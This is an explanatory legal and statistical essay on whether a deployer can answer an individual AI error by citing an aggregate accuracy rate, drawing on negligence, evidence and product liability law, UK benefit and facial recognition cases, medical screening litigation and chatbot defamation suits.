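# Can an aggregate accuracy rate discharge a deployer's duty for individual errors?

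## What does an accuracy rate say about a single decision?

Organisations now use artificial intelligence to screen benefit claims, read medical scans, drive cars and pick faces out of a crowd. All of these systems make mistakes, and organisations usually describe how many with an aggregate accuracy rate, the share of a system's outputs that are correct over a stated set of cases. They often answer a complaint about one mistake with that rate, telling a claimant who lost a payment, or a patient whose tumour the software missed, that the system is right 95% of the time. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about how good this reply is, partly because people use the same number for several purposes.

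On 23 February 2024 police officers near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a volunteer community worker, because a live facial recognition system had matched his face to a picture of his brother, who was on a police watchlist. The officers questioned him and asked him to prove who he was, and when he declined to give fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. Thompson and the campaigner Silkie Carlo sued London's Metropolitan Police and lost in the High Court, in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). The court ruled on whether the force's policy had clear enough rules to prevent arbitrary decisions, and that policy dated from September 2024, more than six months after the stop. Welcoming the judgment in the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, its commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, said that more than three million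 faces had passed the cameras in a year, "resulting in just 12 false alerts, none of which led to an arrest". Those figures are good evidence that the system seldom errs, but it is much less clear that they are an adequate reply to Thompson's complaint about his own stop.

The deployer of an AI system is the person or body that uses it on others, here the Metropolitan Police, as distinct from the developer who built it. A duty is something the deployer owes to somebody, in law or in morality, such as reasonable care or a fair hearing. A breach is a failure to take the care that a legal duty requires. A deployer can take that care and still make a harmful mistake, or neglect it for years and, by luck, harm nobody.

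### The measures behind the rate

An accuracy rate combines two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a report that a condition is present when it is absent, and a false negative is a report that it is absent when it is present. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, wants test makers to report the two separately. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) defines sensitivity as the share of people with the condition who test positive, and specificity as the share of people without it who test negative. The false positive rate is one minus specificity, or the share of people without the condition who test positive.

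The FDA works through a study of 220 people, of whom 51 have the condition. The test finds 44 of the 51 and clears 168 of the other 169, so its sensitivity is 86% and its specificity is 99%. Overall, the test is right about 212 people, or 96%, but it misses about one in seven of those who have the condition.

Two further measures connect these figures to a single result. The base rate is how common the condition is in the population tested, and the predictive value of a positive result is the share of flagged people who have the condition. The overall rate shows neither, which is why Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), calls overall accuracy "not a particularly useful measure" in *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023). The ICO gives the example of an inbox where 90% of the mail is spam. A filter that labels every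 message as spam is 90% accurate, but it blocks every genuine email.

### A worked example

Suppose an agency runs 100,000 benefit claims through a screening system with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. If 2% of the claims are ineligible, the system flags 1,900 of the 2,000 ineligible claims and misses 100. It also wrongly flags 4,900 of the 98,000 eligible claims.

| | Ineligible | Eligible | Total |
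|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,900 | 4,900 | 6,800 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 93,100 | 93,200 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The system has handled 95,000 of 100,000 claims correctly, so the agency can truthfully tell any complainant that the system is 95% accurate. But only 1,900 of the 6,800 people it flagged are ineligible, a predictive value of 28%. The other 72% have valid claims. A system that flagged nobody would be wrong about only 2,000 claims, making it 98% accurate.

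The cause is the size of the two groups: 5% of a very large group is more people than 95% of a small one. In general,

predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

If one claim in five were ineligible, the same system would flag 19,000 people correctly and 4,000 wrongly. Its predictive value would be 83%, though its accuracy would still be 95%. At the original base rate, the agency would have to cut the false positive rate from 5% to about 0.1% for 95% of the people it flags to be ineligible. Also at the original base rate, about 99.9% of the people the system clears are eligible. The quoted 95% is therefore not the system's accuracy for either group, and complaints about wrongful suspicion come only from the people it flags.

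The 2% figure is realistic. In a written answer to the UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the British government put benefit fraud at 2.2% and said that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. But it is testing a model that selects claims for review, with staff making the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

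Britain's tax authority, HMRC, has produced something close to the worked example with an ordinary data match and no AI. It compared airline travel records with its list of people receiving Child Benefit, which requires parents to live in the UK. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) puts overall fraud and error in that benefit at 2.0% of spending, though the share of claims may differ. In the first full rollout, HMRC confirmed 38% of the matches it investigated as ineligible. A match was therefore an excellent lead for an investigator, but it was more likely than not a mistake about the person it flagged. HMRC suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, before the person had a chance to reply.

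### What moves the rate

How far a positive result can be trusted depends on the people tested as well as on the system. At a base rate of 2%, the predictive value of the FDA's hypothetical test would fall from 98% to about 75%, with no change in the test itself. Live facial recognition is an extreme case, because hardly anyone who walks past a camera is on a watchlist. The Metropolitan Police reported a false alert rate of 0.0003% across more than three million scanned faces, according to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Their false alert rate was also about 0.0003%, even though their only alert was wrong.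 One alert is far too few to judge a system by, but the example shows how much a low false alert rate can depend on counting everyone who walked past.

Developers can unintentionally overstate a test's accuracy by leaving out the hard cases. A study that includes only very healthy and very sick people, for example, gives an overly optimistic picture of how the test will perform in use, which the FDA calls spectrum bias. An accuracy rate can also become outdated. The ICO points out that populations change and people adapt their behaviour to the system, so a rate measured on last year's customers may not hold for this year's.

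An accuracy rate also depends on what someone decides to count as an error. *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), on the blog SmarterArticles, describes how staff at a Sainsbury's in London ordered a customer, Warren Rajah, to leave after a facial recognition alert about another person. The retailer and the supplier, Facewatch, both blamed human error, which keeps Rajah out of any count of the technology's mistakes. In Cardiff, staff at a B&M shop told Byron Long that he had stolen £75 of goods on an earlier visit, when CCTV showed that he had bought and paid for one packet of cat treats. A perfect face match would not have helped him, because the accusation was already false before he returned to the shop.

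An accuracy rate also depends on its denominator. The National Audit Office gives two success rates for HMRC's 2024 pilot of its travel-data scheme, 61% of enquiries and 54% of matches. Both are correct. HMRC had first checked payroll records and dropped 12% of the matches, because those people evidently still had jobs in the UK. The 54% rate counts the dropped matches and the 61% rate leaves them out.

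Every accuracy rate also depends on somebody's view of the right answer. Medical researchers compare a new test with a reference standard, the best available method of establishing whether the condition is present, and the FDA says that professional opinion and practice determine that method. Where no such standard exists, the FDA wants makers to report agreement with another test and not to call it sensitivity or specificity, because two tests can agree and both be wrong. For some tasks, such as spotting offensive posts, no objective answer is available, and the ICO warns that a high score may mean only that the system reproduces the average opinion of the people who labelled the data. The ICO's *Statistical accuracy* adds that if the labels are wrong, nobody can rely on a figure derived from them.

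New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), which supports people after injuries, shows how this can happen inside an office. *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants for staff to consider* (Bradley, 2026) describes a language model that searches case files for weekly payments that staff might stop. When staff checked the first version's output, roughly 80% proved to be false positives, and ACC revised the tool. ACC's goal was for the model to "correctly identify claims that can be suspended quickly by the clinical advisors", so a flag is correct if an advisor then recommends suspension. Advisors did so for about 15% of claims under manual review and for 23.5% with the tool. The increase may well reflect better targeting, but if the flag influences the advisor, it also helps produce the recommendation that counts it as correct. ACC itself listed over-reliance on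 the tool among the risks, and its instructions had staff ask advisors for reasons to think that the injury was not the cause of the person's incapacity, although the question ACC had drafted for them was more neutral.

### One person, many groups

In its reply to the complainant, the agency reasons that because the system is right about 95% of claims, it is probably right about hers. That inference is sound enough for someone who knows nothing else about the claim. But the complainant knows that the system flagged her, and it is right about 28% of flagged claimants. She also belongs to many other groups, each with its own accuracy rate. Statisticians and philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among these groups the reference class problem.

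Suppose that 10,000 of the 98,000 eligible claimants have irregular earnings, and that the system wrongly flags 20% of them. They receive 2,000 of the 4,900 wrongful flags. The other 2,900 go to the remaining 88,000 claimants, a false positive rate of 3.3%. The overall rate is still 5%, but that is not the rate for either group. If the complainant has irregular earnings but has also lived at one address for thirty years, and long-settled claimants have a very low false positive rate, no calculation settles which rate applies to her.

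HMRC's Child Benefit checks wrongly flagged some Northern Ireland residents because of gaps in travel data. These residents had flown out from Northern Ireland, come home through Dublin and crossed the land border by road, so the data showed a departure and no return. The pilot, which covered 200,000 recipients and found 5,000 suspected cases, had not exposed the fault. In Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*, senior HMRC official Jonathan Athow explained that probably only 140 of the cases examined were in Northern Ireland, which he thought might have been too few to reveal the problem. The pilot's success rate, though accurate overall, was therefore almost useless for judging a decision about a family in Belfast.

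A common answer is to use the narrowest group for which reliable figures exist. This helps, but narrower groups, though more relevant, contain fewer cases. Eight of ten false alerts in the Metropolitan Police's report involved people from black ethnic backgrounds. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. That may be correct, but one would expect the same reply about almost any small group, whether or not the system treated it fairly. If the group is narrowed to the complainant alone, there is no rate, only the question of whether she is eligible. Statisticians make a related distinction between a marginal guarantee, which holds on average over all cases, and a conditional guarantee, which holds for each kind of case.

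### Four uses of a rate

Deployers quote accuracy rates to justify using a system, to prove what happened in one case, to measure how much care they took, and to excuse an error. Each of these uses needs different evidence.

Averages are best suited to justifying the system as a whole. The deployer must choose before anyone knows whom the errors will affect, so it makes sense to add up the expected gains and losses and compare them with the alternative. HMRC used this reasoning when it judged that a small burden of proof on some eligible families was better than making every family reconfirm its claim periodically. The overall accuracy rate is still not enough, because false positives and false negatives harm different people in different ways. The estimate can also be wrong. In HMRC's case, the burden on families turned out to include a sudden loss of income.

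To serve as proof in a single case, a rate must be a predictive value for people in the complainant's position. Civil courts generally treat a fact as proved when it is more likely than not. In the worked example, a flag raises the chance of ineligibility from 2% to 28%, which justifies checking the file but is far too low to support a finding. The ICO tells organisations to record such outputs as "statistically informed guesses rather than facts". It is harder to say whether even a high predictive value is enough to decide against one person. The same question arises with risk scores, which predict a person's behaviour from other people's records.

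A rate can measure care if it can be compared with something, such as the rate that a feasible precaution would have achieved. HMRC dropped the upfront payroll check after its pilot, largely because it thought the check too complicated for the temporary staff it had to use. The share of matches that it confirmed as ineligible then fell from 54% to 38%. HMRC attributes the fall to its decision to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone, and the National Audit Office agrees that the two stages are hard to compare. HMRC's removal of a safeguard without a formal assessment of the risk is better evidence about its care. A deployer may have a good rate despite similar carelessness, or a poor one despite having done all that anyone could.

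When a deployer cites an accuracy rate to excuse an error, everyone already accepts that the decision was wrong, so the rate can no longer show that it was probably right. The deployer is instead arguing that the rate means it owes nothing further. But an agency that knows its false positive rate is 5% knows before it starts that it will flag about 4,900 eligible people. It cannot claim to be surprised by them, and it has time to arrange checks, explanations, appeals or repayment. HMRC did offer compensation for financial loss or distress, and by April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200.

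### Three bodies of law

Negligence law lets a person claim damages from someone who owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused them harm. Courts ask whether the defendant took the care a reasonable person would have taken in the circumstances. An accuracy rate is therefore relevant mainly as a measure of the defendant's care.

Due process is the American constitutional rule that government may not take a person's life, liberty or property without a fair procedure, which usually means notice and a chance to be heard. British courts enforce comparable requirements, called procedural fairness. Error rates matter because American courts weigh the risk of a mistaken decision when they determine how much procedure a person should get.

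Anti-discrimination law forbids employers, public bodies and others from treating people worse because of characteristics such as race or sex. In the United States and Britain, it can also apply to a neutral rule that disadvantages one group without good enough justification. A claim against such a rule needs separate rates for each group. Thompson, who is Black, and Carlo did not bring such a claim or challenge the policy under the equality duty that British law places on public bodies. On the evidence before it, the High Court was not persuaded that concerns about discrimination made the policy unlawful.

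## Does a good overall record excuse one careless mistake?

Under negligence law, a person's good overall record usually does not excuse one careless mistake. Suppose a driver checks her mirror before 9,999 out of 10,000 lane changes, and knocks down a cyclist the one time she forgets. Hardly anyone drives more carefully, but she will normally have to pay for the cyclist's injuries, because a court asks whether she took reasonable care over that lane change, and she did not.

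In *Res Ipsa Loquitur and Compliance Error*, the American law professor Mark Grady (1994) uses "compliance error" to mean a single lapse by someone who normally takes the right precaution. He separates the care that the law requires from how consistently people deliver it. The law does not require an airline to fit a cargo door as strong as a vault's or to inspect it endlessly, and one inspection before each take-off may be enough. But an inspector who checks thousands of doors will eventually forget one, and courts mostly treat that lapse as negligence.

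To decide how much care is reasonable, judges often weigh costs against risks. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard, Judge Learned Hand put the test as a formula. A person is negligent to leave out a precaution if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, L is the size of the possible loss, and P is how much the precaution would have reduced the chance of that loss.

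Suppose a mirror check takes a driver one cent's worth of effort, and skipping it adds a one in 100,000 chance of a $50,000 accident. The expected loss is 50 cents, so skipping the check is negligent. Now suppose she changes lanes 10,000 times in a year and forgets to check once. Her lapse adds 50 cents to the year's expected losses. If she could prevent it only by concentrating much harder on every journey, the burden of that effort would far exceed 50 cents, and the formula would not require it. So the lapse is negligent, although a driver who lapses this rarely is already as careful as the formula requires.

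Grady thinks courts usually look at the single occasion and underestimate how hard it is to be perfectly consistent. The result is a "pocket of strict liability" inside negligence law, where even sensible people are sometimes liable. He quotes an estimate that drivers make an error every two miles and have a collision every 61,000 miles. That is about 30,000 errors for each collision, and a court hears only about the one that led to the collision.

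In one of Grady's cases, an amusement park employee had to brake each roller coaster car as it came to a curve. The employee missed one, the car left the track, and the court called the miss negligence in itself. In another, a lawyer forgot to file an injured client's claim in time. The jury found for the lawyer, and an appeal court upheld the verdict because lawyers need not be infallible. In 1994 Grady thought the roller coaster ruling was the more typical.

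He later found that American juries often forgive careless mistakes. Grady (2019), in *The American Negligence Rule*, collects cases in which juries excused drivers who had run into stationary cars and surgeons who had left sponges inside patients. In *Minnegren v. Nozar* (2016), a Californian driver who had gone through a stop sign told the jury that he was "only human". The jury found for him, and the appeal court let the verdict stand. So one jury might forgive the driver who forgot her mirror, and another might find against her on the same facts. Judges seldom tell jurors that they have this power, and most other common-law countries no longer use juries in negligence cases. A jury might also forgive a deployer with a good record, but the deployer has no right to be forgiven.

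### Proving that someone is careful

In an American federal court, the driver may not even be able to tell the jury how careful she usually is. Rule 404, in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023), bars using evidence of a person's character to show that the person acted in character on a particular occasion. The committee that drafted the rule relied on a Californian report, which warned that such evidence proves little, distracts jurors from what happened and tempts them to reward good people and punish bad ones. In civil cases, character evidence is "never admissible" for this purpose, according to a 2006 committee note in Justia's *Rule 405*.

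Habit is treated differently from character. Rule 406, in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Rules of Evidence* (2011), allows evidence of a person's habit, or of an organisation's routine practice, to show what they did on a particular occasion. A careful character is a general tendency to act prudently, whereas a habit is a regular response to one specific situation. A court should therefore exclude evidence that someone is a careful driver but could admit evidence that she always stopped at a certain junction, as *Habit and Character Distinguished* explains.

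Checking a mirror 9,999 times in 10,000 looks very much like a habit. If the driver said she had checked the mirror and the cyclist said she had not, she could use that habit as evidence that she had. A hospital could likewise use its routine of having a radiologist review every AI result as evidence that somebody reviewed the plaintiff's scan. But the habit is only evidence of what happened, and the rule does not make it an excuse once the driver admits that she forgot.

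Courts also mostly bar plaintiffs from using a defendant's earlier mistakes as evidence. Grady argues that every surgeon and pharmacist errs, so evidence of two forgotten sponges could ruin a surgeon who is no worse than the rest. Courts are more willing to admit evidence of an object's record. They have allowed evidence that people had already tripped over a particular cement divider and that nobody had ever reported a fall on a particular staircase. An AI system's error record seems closer to the staircase's than to the surgeon's, so a court might well admit it whichever side offered it.

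In *The Case for Abolishing the Civil Character-Evidence Rule* (2024), Steven Goode argues for ending the ban on character evidence in civil cases altogether. That would help defendants who dispute what happened, but not a driver who admits the lapse. A more promising argument for deployers comes from Grady, who says that the rate of a person's lapses is what matters and that courts ignore it largely because nobody can measure it cheaply. A deployer can log every output and check a sample. It can be hard to know which outputs were wrong, as New Zealand's injury insurer found, but it is much easier than counting how often a driver forgets her mirror. If courts ever began to judge defendants by their rates, AI systems would be the natural place to start. Courts would still have to explain why the cyclist should bear the cost of a lapse that the driver could have avoided.

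### Misses that careful readers make

The driver could have checked her mirror every time. Medical screening is harder to judge, because even a careful reader of scans or smears will miss some cancers.

In *Penney, Palmer and Cannon v East Kent Health Authority* (1999), three women who developed invasive cancer sued over earlier cervical smears that a hospital laboratory had reported as negative. Trained screeners, not doctors, had read the slides, and experts who re-examined them could see abnormal cells. The health authority's experts argued that a reasonably competent screener could still have mistaken the cells for harmless ones. Under the *Bolam* test, from a 1957 English case, a professional is not negligent if a responsible body of professional opinion would accept what they did.

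The Court of Appeal accepted that a false negative does not by itself show negligence. It asked what was on each slide, whether a screener taking reasonable care could have failed to see it, and whether a competent screener who saw it could have called the slide negative. It held that the judge must decide as a matter of fact what was on the slide, even if the experts disagree. The evidence on classification was that a screener should pass a smear as negative only if absolutely confident that it was normal. The women won because these slides left room for doubt.

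Many in the profession thought this an impossible standard. R. M. Wilson's *Screening for Breast and Cervical Cancer as a Common Cause for Litigation* (2000), in the BMJ, argued that a false negative may belong to an irreducible minimum of errors. No screening programme catches everything, but "absolute confidence" is less demanding than it sounds, because a screener who was unsure did not have to get the answer right. She could pass the slide to a senior colleague, or the laboratory could ask for another smear. The programme's miss rate explained how a miss could happen without negligence, but the court still had to decide whether these misses had.

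American radiologists have had a similar argument about their own error rates. The radiologist Leonard Berlin discussed it in *Radiologic Errors and Malpractice* (2007). Radiologists commonly quote an error rate of about 30% for abnormal images, which readers miss or misread, and about 4% for everyday practice. The second rate is lower mainly because most everyday images are normal, and a patient with a missed tumour belongs to the group with the 30% rate.

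The radiologists' best argument is that hindsight makes misses look worse than they were. When Muhm and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic (1983) reviewed a lung cancer screening programme, they could find about 90% of the tumours in the outer parts of the lung on earlier X-rays. A tumour is easy to see once a reader knows where it is. If every visible miss were negligent, nearly all of those readers would have been negligent, which is hard to believe.

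The average is still a poor defence. Suppose that 100 scans contain tumours, 50 obvious and 50 faint, and that a careful radiologist misses two of the obvious ones and 28 of the faint ones. Her overall miss rate is 30%. A patient whose faint tumour was missed has a weak claim, because careful readers miss 56% of those. A patient whose obvious tumour was missed has a strong claim, perhaps for a compliance error, because careful readers miss only 4% of those. Quoting 30% would mislead both patients. An average also includes the misses of tired and hurried readers, so a radiologist can match it without being careful. And if matching the average were a complete defence, no patient of an average radiologist could win a claim.

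### Choosing the system and handling the case

A deployer can breach its duty by choosing a system that no reasonable organisation would have used, or by choosing a good system and then handling one person's case carelessly.

An accuracy rate is strong evidence about whether the choice to deploy a system was reasonable. If a hospital can show that its software misses fewer cancers than its radiologists used to, in similar patients and without many more false alarms, it has gone a long way towards justifying the purchase. American evidence law treats a driver's record similarly. When somebody sues a car's owner for lending it to an incompetent driver, the driver's incompetence is part of what the plaintiff has to prove, and the drafting committee's notes to Rule 404 say that the rule's ban on character evidence does not cover it. The driver's record can therefore show whether the owner should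 have lent her the car, though it cannot show whether she forgot to check her mirror.

In Grady's terms, buying the system is like installing a durable safety device, which courts judge by weighing costs and benefits. Reviewing each output is like checking a mirror, a precaution that staff must repeat every time and will sometimes forget.

An accuracy rate is weak evidence about how staff handled a case. How well they handled it depends on whether they looked at the output, whether they knew anything that contradicted it, and how much harm they did before checking. The rate can count against them, as HMRC's 38% does, because a rate that low was a good reason to ask parents before stopping their payments.

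Andrew Selbst argues in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) that with many AI tools, no one will have handled the error carelessly. Nobody is negligent unless more care would have prevented the harm. A diagnostic tool is valuable because it can find patterns that doctors cannot, so when the tool and the doctor disagree, the doctor often has no principled way to tell which is wrong. Only the decision to use the tool is left to judge. If a lower error rate made that decision reasonable, the doctor cannot be negligent for missing an error that no human could have detected, and holding her liable anyway would be strict liability.

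The injured patient then loses on both grounds, because the deployer chose well and did nothing wrong afterwards. Selbst expects such patients to go uncompensated regularly, even if AI reduces the total number of injuries. In effect, the aggregate rate would excuse the error, although no court would have said so. He does not think self-driving cars raise the same problem, because anyone can see that a car has hit something. The next questions there are whether the manufacturer is liable and whether a court should compare the car with a human driver or with a "reasonable computer".

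Selbst accepts that some errors are detectable. He describes a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia that had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, probably because asthma patients noticed their symptoms early and got emergency treatment. A doctor who could see this pattern would know not to send an asthma patient home, and might be negligent if she did. Staff can also learn a tool's weak points with experience, as they did with a system for detecting sepsis at Duke University's hospitals. But Selbst points out that if the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer, doctors who saw the link would not have known whether to believe it.

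His argument is strongest if the doctor has to accept or reject the output on the spot, with nothing else to go on. Often she can instead repeat the test, order a different one, ask a colleague or wait. Selbst mentions a proposal by the law professor Nicholson Price that would build on this. A doctor could follow an AI recommendation of extra monitoring without any special validation, but a recommendation of a powerful drug would need more validation, and some recommendations, such as thalidomide for a pregnant woman, would never be acceptable. The care required would depend on the harm a wrong answer could do, which the doctor can usually foresee.

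Deployers can still foresee that errors will occur, even if they cannot foresee which cases will be affected. The benefits agency in the worked example cannot tell which of its flags are wrong, but it knows that thousands are. The agency could be negligent if it does not provide for those errors, for example by letting claimants reply before it stops their payments. This argument helps only the claimants whom such a step would have protected. A patient harmed by an error that no reasonable check would have caught still has no claim in negligence, so Selbst's conclusion holds for her.

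### Whether a better system must be used

Even if a good accuracy rate can make it reasonable to use a system, Oxford Law Blogs' *From Optional to Obligatory*, by Amelie Sophie Berz, argues that under English law a better rate does not make it unreasonable to decline to use it. A patient might complain that her clinician should have used an AI device, or should have followed its diagnosis instead of overruling it. Berz replies that a clinician often cannot tell from a published hit rate how likely the device is to be wrong about her own patients, who may differ from those in the test data. The clinician would also have to know how the device compares with her own judgement, and clinicians differ in skill.

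Berz therefore thinks that a duty to use a device would usually require information about its data, design and limits, and that a duty to follow a particular output would require some explanation of it. Guidance from a public body could also settle the matter. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which issues guidelines for clinicians, has the resources to test devices, unlike an individual doctor. Until such guidance exists, the *Bolam* test may well protect both clinicians who use a device and those who refuse.

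This cannot be a permanent rule. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held tugboat owners liable for not fitting their boats with radios. If a system is cheap, well tested on local patients and clearly better than the clinicians, refusing to use it will eventually look negligent too. Berz's objection to a duty to follow the system in every case is more lasting. A clinician may know something about a patient that the software does not, and the system's better average record does not show that it is right when she has a specific reason to doubt it.

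### What mock jurors make of error rates

Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, tested how ordinary people judge a radiologist who disagrees with AI. They gave 1,334 participants a short account of a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. They randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had found the abnormality, then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

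| Share siding with the patient | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI used | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Radiologists who overruled a correct AI fared much worse than those who had worked alone. An AI that made the same mistake gave radiologists little or no protection.

Some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong. If the AI had flagged the abnormality, they were told its false discovery rate, the share of its flags that are wrong. If it had missed the abnormality, they were told its false omission rate, the share of its all-clears that are wrong. This information helped the radiologist in both situations, and it helped more for the brain bleed than for the cancer.

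This was a reasonable way to use the rates. If many of an AI's flags are false, a radiologist who rejects one is not obviously careless. If its all-clears are almost always right, relying on one is easier to defend. These rates describe the kind of output the radiologist had in front of her, so they are more relevant than overall accuracy to how she handled the case, though they don't account for what was visible on the scan.

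The participants read a short summary, with no witnesses, no opposing lawyers and no discussion with other jurors, so the percentages are a poor guide to real verdicts. The comparison between the groups is more useful. It suggests that disagreeing with an AI flag on the file is legally dangerous for a radiologist, even when it is sensible. Radiologists who know this may order more tests for healthy patients.

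### Chatbots that defame people

Chatbots are a pure case of Selbst's problem because no employee looks at each answer before the user sees it. American courts have begun to deal with it in defamation cases, where people sue over false statements that damage their reputations.

Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, sued OpenAI over a ChatGPT answer that falsely described a lawsuit as accusing him of embezzling money from a gun-rights foundation. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit, which had nothing to do with Walters. The journalist soon discovered that the answer was wrong and never published it. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Its reasons included that the journalist had seen warnings about errors and that Walters had suffered no loss for which he could recover damages.

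The court also held that OpenAI had not been negligent. Walters's lawyers argued that a careful company would not release a system that invents accusations against people. The judge answered that this standard would amount to strict liability, because OpenAI would be liable for any mistake, however much care it had taken. OpenAI had undisputed expert evidence that it led the industry in reducing false output, and Walters had no evidence of what else a reasonable company would have done.

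OpenAI's general efforts were therefore good evidence of its care, since Walters's complaint was that it should not have released the system. The ruling is less helpful to a company that has already heard about a particular false statement. Nobody can predict which falsehood a chatbot will produce next, but after a complaint the developer can foresee that the chatbot may repeat that one and can try to stop it. The case is also weak authority on negligence alone, because the court had other grounds for its decision.

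A year later, Google failed to get a similar suit dismissed. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, says that Google's Bard chatbot falsely accused him of sexual assault, linked him to a white supremacist and offered arguments for his execution. On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court let the case continue, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). She applied ordinary defamation precedents and left the new questions about AI for later. Starbuck also claims, with the chatbot as his source, that Google deliberately biased the model against him, and she declined to rule that out.

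The two rulings are compatible because they came at different stages. OpenAI won after both sides had gathered evidence, while Google asked the court to dismiss its case before that stage. Starbuck still has to prove his claims, and Google can still present evidence of the care it took. If he can prove deliberate bias, a low overall error rate will not excuse it, because his complaint would no longer be about an accident.

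Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), suggests a way to help people in Walters's position without abandoning negligence. He would let a plaintiff reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness if an AI model clearly performed less safely than people are entitled to expect, or did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong. He would also extend the duty of care to some economic and emotional injuries, because a chatbot can do serious harm without causing physical injury.

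His proposal resembles an old rule called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". American courts let a jury infer negligence from an airliner crash even if nobody knows why the plane crashed. An airline's excellent safety record does not defeat the inference and may even strengthen it. Suppose that ten million flights produce one crash that no care could have prevented and nine that result from lapses. Any given crash is then 90% likely to have resulted from a lapse. If better engineering eliminates the unavoidable crash, the figure rises to 100%.

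The same reasoning does not carry over easily to chatbots, which can make false statements even when their developers have been careful. A false answer is therefore much weaker evidence of negligence than a plane crash. Ramakrishnan's rule would need another basis, such as developers holding most of the evidence about how they built and tested their models. The rule would also only get the plaintiff to a jury, where the developer could still defend itself by showing how much care it had taken, using its error rate as part of that defence.

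## Is an AI error a faulty product or an accepted cost of the design?

A manufacturer can lose a product liability case even if it took every possible care, because the court examines the product and not the manufacturer's conduct. Whether a low error rate helps the manufacturer depends largely on the kind of defect.

Suppose a company sells a million kettles, and ten of them leave the factory with a cracked handle that breaks and scalds somebody. American lawyers call the crack a manufacturing defect because it departs from the product's intended design. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law that many American courts follow, the seller is strictly liable for such a defect, meaning it is liable "even though all possible care was exercised". Even if the company proves that only one in 100,000 of its kettles is defective and that no rival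 does better, it still has to pay all ten people.

Suppose that all million kettles have a lid that can fall off if somebody tips them too far, and that this scalds another ten people. Any claim must be for a design defect, a fault in the design itself, and the court will usually weigh the design's risks against its benefits over all uses. The injured person normally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. If a locking lid would add $5 to every kettle, the company would have to spend $5 million to prevent ten scalds, so it would probably win. The low injury rate that justifies the design also defeats each individual claim. The ten people scalded because of the lids would get nothing, although they are hurt just as badly as the ten with the bad handles.

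An AI error does not fit neatly into either category. Copies of a program are normally identical, so if a car's software fails to recognise a pedestrian in a certain light, every car in the fleet will tend to fail in the same way. This differs from one of Grady's compliance errors, in which a driver forgets to look. On that view, almost every AI error is a design error, apart from those caused by a broken sensor or a corrupted file.

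Whether an AI error departs from the intended design depends on what counts as the design. A self-driving car that hit a pedestrian conformed to its design if the design is the trained model, but departed from it if the design is what the engineers wanted, which was a car that stops for pedestrians. A kettle maker's drawings would settle this question, but nobody specifies in advance what a neural network should do in every situation. The developer will therefore prefer the first definition and the victim the second.

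### Blood, pacemakers and hips

British and European law applies the same test to every sort of defect, so judges do not have to decide which sort a product has. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive of 1985, and the Consumer Protection Act 1987 that put it into British law, a product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. Judges have still had to decide what a known failure rate means for one injured person, and have reached very different answers.

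In *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (Queen's Bench Division, 2001), 114 people sued because they had caught hepatitis C from blood or blood products. Doctors had known that some donated blood carried such an infection, but scientists identified the virus only in 1988, and routine screening in England and Wales began in September 1991. The blood authorities argued that the public could expect them to take reasonably available precautions, but not to supply only clean blood. They also pointed out that they had to supply blood because hospitals needed it.

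Mr Justice Burton ruled for the patients. He held that it did not matter whether the authorities could have avoided the infections, because the directive was meant to spare injured people from having to argue about precautions. An infected bag was a "non-standard" product, different from what the producer intended the public to receive. Doctors knew of the risk but rarely told their patients, so the public had never accepted it and was entitled to expect blood free from infection. Burton drew on a German case in which a mineral water bottle exploded because of a crack no inspection could have found, and the court treated such rare and inevitable failures as defects.

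The authorities also relied on a defence for producers who could not have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Burton held that this defence covers only unknown dangers, so a producer that knows some units are dangerous cannot use it merely because it is unable to tell which ones. A developer that publishes an error rate is in much the same position. On Burton's reasoning, the rate is evidence that the developer knew of the danger and chose to keep supplying the product.

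He did allow producers one exception. If the public knows and accepts that a proportion of the products will be faulty, a court may decide that the public is entitled to expect no better. The producer of a chatbot might benefit from this if every user is told that it can make mistakes. The exception is harder to apply to a driverless car, because it may injure pedestrians who have never read a warning.

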